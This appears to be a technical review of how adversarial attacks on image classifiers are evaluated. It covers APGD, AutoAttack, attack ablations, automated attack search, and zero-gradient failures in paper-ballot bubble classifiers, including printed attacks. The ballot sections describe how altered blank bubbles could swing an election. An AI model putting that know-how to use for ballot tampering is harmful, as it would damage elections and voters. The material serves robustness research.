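When several attacks run in sequence, later ones can skip images that earlier ones have already broken. If a 100-step attack breaks half the images and a 900-step attack runs on the rest, the average is 550 steps per image instead of 1,000. The same sequence therefore takes more steps on a robust model than on a weak one.

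### Curves instead of end points

Suppose loss A breaks 40 of 100 images within 20 steps and then no more, while loss B breaks 10 images every 20 steps until it has broken 60. After 20 steps, robust accuracy is 60% under A and 90% under B. Both are at 60% after 80 steps, and by 120 steps B has lowered it to 40%. A paper that compared the losses at 20 steps would therefore recommend a different one than a paper that compared them at 120.

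Such reversals happen because how fast an attack starts depends on how useful the loss's gradient is near the original image, while where it ends up depends on how well the loss's maximum matches an actual error. The logit loss overtook a rival this way in the transfer tests, as did the non-targeted loss on the tracker posters that had to resemble a picture. A plot of robust accuracy against gradient computations would show where the curves cross and whether either is still falling at the end.

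APGD complicates such a plot because the checkpoints at which it may halve its step size depend on the planned number of steps. In a 100-step run, they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At the first checkpoint, the attack halves the step size unless the loss rose in at least 17 of the 22 steps. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the previous checkpoint and the step size did not change there. In a 1,000-step run, the first checkpoint comes after step 220, so at step 100 the attack is still using its largest step size, whereas the 100-step run has already passed eight checkpoints.

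Croce and Hein ran APGD with planned lengths of 25 to 1,000 steps on four robust models. The longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but ended higher. The loss at step 100 of a 1,000-step run would therefore understate what a 100-step attack can do, so each point on an APGD curve needs its own run. PGD with momentum and a fixed step size does not have this problem, but its loss levelled off below APGD's at every step size, so extra steps added little.

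### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that testers would not have to tune an attack for each new defence. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The table shows how much computation each attack takes and its results on 49 deterministic models. The last column shows the largest gap on any one model between that attack and the best of the four.

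| Part | Cost per image | Below the published robust accuracy | Largest gap to the best part |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 100 steps | 21 models | 89 points |
| APGD on targeted DLR, nine targets | 900 steps | 45 models | 12 points |
| FAB, nine targets | 900 steps | 39 models | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 17 models | 71 points |

FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the Square Attack searches randomly without using gradients. Every part except targeted DLR failed badly on at least one model, but at least one part worked on each model.

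The ensemble left lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported on 48 of the 49 models. The difference was more than 10 points on 13 of them and more than 30 on eight. On the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher. That model's developers had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradient computations per image. AutoAttack came almost as low with 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. (Xie and colleagues later gave AutoAttack's cost as 4,900 steps, which matches neither number nor their sum. Reporting forward and backward passes separately would avoid such confusion.)

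Most of the ensemble's strength comes from having at least one attack that works. On most models, combining all four attacks lowered robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point compared with the best single attack. The largest reduction in the main results was 2.2 points, on a model by Wang and Zhang, where different attacks succeeded on different images.

AutoAttack also found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all nine tests of randomised defences, by more than 10 percentage points in seven. Three of the tests omitted FAB because it stops at or very near the boundary between classes, where errors may not persist. In the other six, FAB left robust accuracy at 63 to 83%, compared with 7 to 49% for APGD on cross-entropy.

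An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For one MNIST model, the developers had also proved a lower bound of 93.32% for all changes within the budget. AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 93.96%, so no attack, however much computation it used, could lower that figure by more than 0.64 points. Most models have no such proof, which is why Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the strongest possible attack.

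### Cheaper evaluations

AutoAttack is slow on large models and data sets, so researchers have looked for a single attack that comes close to its results. BETA and the Probability Margin Attack both came within 0.4 points and ran several times faster.

Whether such a loss of strength matters depends on the decision. A tester picking the best of 20 models can use the fast attack if the leaders are three points apart, but if they are 0.2 points apart, the error is larger than the difference and the tester should run the slower attack on those few models.

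The minimum-margin attack also tries to find the strongest input directly. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) restates its criterion, defining the "most adversarial example" for an image as the one within the budget that has the largest probability margin. The Probability Margin Attack maximises the same quantity.

The probability margin also helps compare attacks on images that neither breaks. If one attack ends at a margin of −0.05 and another at −0.20, the first came closer to causing an error, although both count as failures in robust accuracy. The comparison is useless if the model is so confident that both margins round to −1.

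### Comparing hundreds of attacks

Most comparisons change several things at once. PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack, for example, differ in their losses, their search methods and the way they keep pixel values valid. Sheatsley and colleagues split known attacks into interchangeable parts and tried every combination:

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner's loss, DLR, or the true class's logit alone |
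| Saliency map, which reweights the gradient | Two kinds, or none |
| Norm used for each step | $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ |
| Random start | On or off |
| Change of variables to keep pixels valid | On or off |
| Optimiser | Four kinds |

Multiplying the options gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4, or 576 attacks. Only eight of them already existed.

To rank the attacks, the researchers plot model accuracy against the budget each attack has used, which can include computation. The lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget forms a lower envelope, which represents an ideal attack they call the Pareto Ensemble Attack. Each real attack's score is the area between its own curve and this envelope.

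| Budget | Attack A | Attack B | Lower envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 35% | 10% | 10% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 22.5 for A and 15 for B, so B ranks higher. If the test had stopped at a budget of 2, A would have matched the envelope exactly and B would have ranked lower. The score uses the whole curve, but it still depends on the range of budgets the tester chooses.

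An envelope drawn from average accuracies can also understate what the attacks achieve together. If attack A breaks half of the images and attack B breaks the other half, the envelope shows 50% accuracy. Accuracy would be zero under AutoAttack's rule, which counts an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it.

Sheatsley and colleagues ran the comparison on seven data sets, with robust and ordinary models and three kinds of budget. They found that attack performance was "highly contextual", since the data, the model's training and the type of budget could all change which attack did best. How much a particular part helped also depended on the other parts in the attack, so a loss that does best with one optimiser may not do so with another.

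The study doesn't compare the four families, because all its losses are non-targeted. Carlini and Wagner's loss is a partial exception, since it also penalises the size of the change. The design would suit such a comparison, though, because a targeted loss and a guided loss added to the options would each be tested with every optimiser and norm.

### Searching for the loss automatically

If the best attack depends on the model, a tester could search for it separately for each model. Experts already do this by hand. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021), which aims to automate the search, reports that Tramèr and colleagues used nine loss functions to break 13 defences.

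The Adaptive AutoAttack tool chooses an existing attack and its settings, a loss, and modifications that make the network easier to attack. The loss can use different formulas, take logits or probabilities as input, and target any wrong class or the most probable wrong classes. The tool can also replace the usual loss with one that matches the logits or internal features of an image from another class.

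The tool first searches for a useful change to the network, such as removing a layer that blocks gradients, and judges each change by running APGD on cross-entropy. It then builds a sequence of attacks. At each step, it looks for the attack that breaks the most remaining images, adds it, and drops the images it broke.

To save time, the tool tries many attacks on a few images and only the best on more. Suppose it starts with 64 candidates on 100 images. It then tests the best 16 on 200 images and the best four of those on 400, and picks the winner. This takes 11,200 attacks on single images, while testing all 64 candidates on 400 images would take 25,600.

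Yao and colleagues tested 24 defences. On ten of them, the tool found 3.0 to 50.8% more adversarial inputs than AutoAttack did, and on the others it was about as strong or slightly stronger. Every input it finds is a real error within the budget, so the wide search is a fair test of the model. But the result is weak evidence about losses, because the tool may have changed the attack, the network and the loss together, and the gain over AutoAttack can't be attributed to any one of them.

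The first stage may also be unreliable if cross-entropy gives zero gradients on a model, because many changes to the network could then look equally useless. Running that stage with a margin loss as well would reduce the risk.

### Signs that an attack has failed

A high robust accuracy can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. Several results point to the attack.

| Result | Why it points to the attack |
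|---|---|
| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | The attacker could have replaced the image with one from another class |
| Accuracy rises as the budget grows | A larger budget still allows every smaller change |
| Many gradients are exactly zero | PGD has no direction to follow |
| An attack without gradients does better | The stronger access should have allowed at least the same errors |
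| More restarts keep finding errors | The search has not levelled off |
| Another loss finds many more errors | The first loss missed errors that exist |
| The loss improves but the answers stay correct | The loss may not match the success criterion |

The first two results prove that the attack missed errors, provided the test evaluates the model on the same images that the attack optimised. The first also requires a truly unlimited budget. If an attack may change only 20 of 2,000 pixels, the model can still classify images correctly even when those pixels may take any value.

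An attack that doesn't use gradients can beat one that does, even on ordinary models. On the nine MNIST models, the Square Attack was the strongest attack in AutoAttack or tied for strongest, leading by up to 5.6 points. The gap was larger on a 2020 CIFAR-10 model by Xiao and colleagues, which classified 79.3% of unaltered images correctly. FAB did not lower that figure. APGD lowered it to 40.0% with cross-entropy and 32.3% with targeted DLR, while the Square Attack lowered it to 20.4%.

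The useful measure for restarts is how many new images each one breaks. If a single run has a 10% chance of breaking a particular image, ten runs have a 65% chance and 100 runs almost always succeed. A tester who stopped after one run would count most such images as robust. If the tenth restart still breaks nearly as many new images as the second, the reported accuracy depends mainly on how many restarts the tester ran.

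Changing the loss normally makes little difference to the measured robust accuracy. On the 2018 CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, APGD gave a robust accuracy of 44.8% with cross-entropy and 44.3% with targeted DLR. On a model that Pang and colleagues published in 2020, it gave 57.1% with cross-entropy and 43.5% with targeted DLR, while the paper that introduced the model had reported 55.0%. A gap that large is a reason to try more losses, because targeted DLR may also be missing adversarial examples.

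The last sign in the table has two possible causes. The loss may fail the consistency test described earlier, or the attack may need more steps. The tester can find out which by running the attack for longer. If the loss levels off and the answers are still correct, the tester should change the loss.

These checks can expose a weak attack, but an attack that passes them may still be weak. Only a proof, like the one for the MNIST model, can bound how much the attack has missed.

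### Ballot bubbles with zero gradients

Several of these signs appeared together in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. The researchers trained six kinds of classifier, from a linear model with about 2,000 parameters to a transformer with 57 million. None came from a real voting machine. The task looks easy because the images are small and have only two classes, "mark" and "non-mark". The researchers trained each model once on clearly blank or filled bubbles and once with borderline marks added.

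Even a fairly high robust accuracy may be inadequate here. Suppose the leading candidate has 45% of the ballots and the other has 43%, with 12% left blank in that race. Every ballot carries an altered empty bubble for the trailing candidate, and the classifier reads one in ten of these as a mark. The trailing candidate gains 1.2 points from the blank ballots. A tenth of the leader's voters now appear to have voted twice, and if 30% of them submit the ballot anyway, the leader loses 1.35 points. The trailing candidate wins by 44.2% to 43.65%, although the model's robust accuracy is 90%. (The vote shares in the paper's version of this example don't add up to 100%, but the outcome is the same.)

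The researchers attacked 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that each model had classified correctly. The table gives robust accuracy under APGD for three of the models trained with borderline marks. The columns are perturbation budgets in units of 1/255.

| Model | Loss | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
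| ResNet-20 | Modified DLR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16 | Modified DLR | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | Cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| SimpleCNN | Modified DLR | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With cross-entropy, all three models keep some accuracy at an unlimited budget, and on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, accuracy rises as the budget grows. PGD with and without momentum also fails on ResNet-20, leaving accuracy at 16.6% at every budget from 4 to 255.

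Mahmood and colleagues then counted the images whose gradient was exactly zero at PGD's first step. The counts come from a separate run, but they nearly match the accuracy that remained after the cross-entropy attack.

| Model and training data | Filled, out of 500 | Blank, out of 500 | Share of all images | Accuracy left at an unlimited budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN, clear bubbles | 500 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% (APGD) |
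| SimpleCNN, with borderline marks | 498 | 0 | 49.8% | 50.0% (APGD) |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | 500 | 500 | 100% | 100% (APGD and PGD) |
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | 23 | 156 | 17.9% | 16.6% (PGD) |

This match suggests that the images with zero gradients never moved, while the attack broke nearly all the others. The exception is APGD on the last model, which left 64.4%. APGD's first steps are much larger than PGD's, and with a large budget they may move the image to a point where the model is again so confident that the gradient vanishes. That would also explain why APGD did best with the smallest budget.

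The zeros come from rounding. For one image of a mark, ResNet-20 gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a lead of 97.8. The probability of the wrong class is then about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, which is below the normal range of single precision, and the calculation rounded it to zero. For a similar-looking mark, the lead was 36.6 and the wrong class had a probability of about $10^{-16}$, which is not zero, so the attack still had a direction. The models also did some calculations in a shorter number format to speed up training, and this can make the problem worse.

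Gao and colleagues observed a related effect when they altered images to raise the model's confidence in the true class. The gradient shrank as the confidence rose.

### Repairing the loss for two classes

DLR needs a third logit for its denominator, so Mahmood and colleagues dropped the denominator for their two-class models:

$$L = \max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y$$

They call this a modified DLR but acknowledge that it is the non-targeted margin loss. Its slopes are still 1 on the wrong logit and −1 on the true one, even for the mark with the lead of 97.8. Without the denominator, the loss depends on the scale of the logits again, but this dependence does not change the sign of its gradient.

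With two classes, it is possible to see exactly what the repair changes. If $m$ is the margin, cross-entropy equals $\log(1 + e^m)$, so

$$\nabla \text{CE} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}\,\nabla m$$

The fraction is always positive, so in exact arithmetic the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel, and APGD would take the same steps with either loss. Any difference should therefore come from the limits of computer arithmetic, and most of the results fit this. On the VGG-16 trained with borderline marks, the two losses were within 0.3 points at every budget up to 64. The clearest exception was Twins, a transformer. With borderline marks and a budget of 4, cross-entropy left 24.3% and the margin left 1.1%, although cross-entropy reached zero at every larger budget. Rounding may explain that gap too, but the researchers did not count zero gradients on Twins.

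On the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles, a single FGSM step on cross-entropy reduced accuracy to zero at an unlimited budget, while every multi-step attack left it at 100%. This is puzzling because the zero gradients at PGD's first step should have stopped FGSM as well. The FGSM runs may have computed the loss differently, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The repair was shown only for APGD, whose result on the other ResNet-20 fell from 64.4% to zero. PGD was not rerun with the new loss, although the same reasoning suggests it would have worked there too.

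### The same test on new models

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* repeated the work in 2026 with newly trained models and more realistic borderline marks. Its procedure is a good example of the unlimited-budget check. The researchers first ran each attack at the largest budget. If accuracy stayed above zero, they changed the number of steps, step size or random start until the attack succeeded, then kept those settings for the smaller budgets.

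Cross-entropy passed this check on the new ResNet-20 but left 1.7% on a transformer called CaiT. In the 2025 study, it had failed on ResNet-20 and worked on CaiT. The type of network therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a loss will work, so a tester has to repeat the check for every trained model. With the two-class margin, the attack reached zero on all the models.

The 2026 study also printed and scanned 144,000 altered bubbles. It compared budgets under several norms, at levels that six election-security experts had judged unnoticeable. The table shows robust accuracy before and after printing for the three strongest attacks, all based on APGD with the margin loss.

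| Model | $\ell_\infty$: digital | Printed | $\ell_1$: digital | Printed | $\ell_2$: digital | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 70.8% | 0% | 94.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 97.1% | 0% | 98.9% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | 50.3% |

On VGG-16, the $\ell_1$ attack was the weakest of the three on digital images but the only one that did much damage when printed. The paper concludes that $\ell_1$ was the most effective printed attack on three of the four models, but only the VGG-16 result is clear. On CaiT, $\ell_1$ beat $\ell_2$ by only two images in 1,000. On ResNet-20, the model classified 97.6% of unaltered printed bubbles correctly and 97.1% under attack, so the attack had almost no effect.

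The figures near 50% also don't show how unevenly the models fail. Half of the images showed blank bubbles and half showed filled ones, and the models often misread all the blank bubbles while reading all the filled ones correctly. Someone who alters ballots before voters receive them can only alter blank bubbles, so a figure of 50% can mean that this attack succeeds every time.

Printing also limits one of the checks. In the 2025 study, ResNet-20's robust accuracy against printed attacks on blank bubbles rose from 96.2% at a budget of 16 to 99.6% at 32. On digital images, such a rise would prove that the attack had missed errors. Here, the attack computed its loss on digital images, which the printer and scanner then changed in ways the loss did not include. To find out whether the loss or the printing caused the rise, a tester needs to run the check on the digital images before printing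 them.
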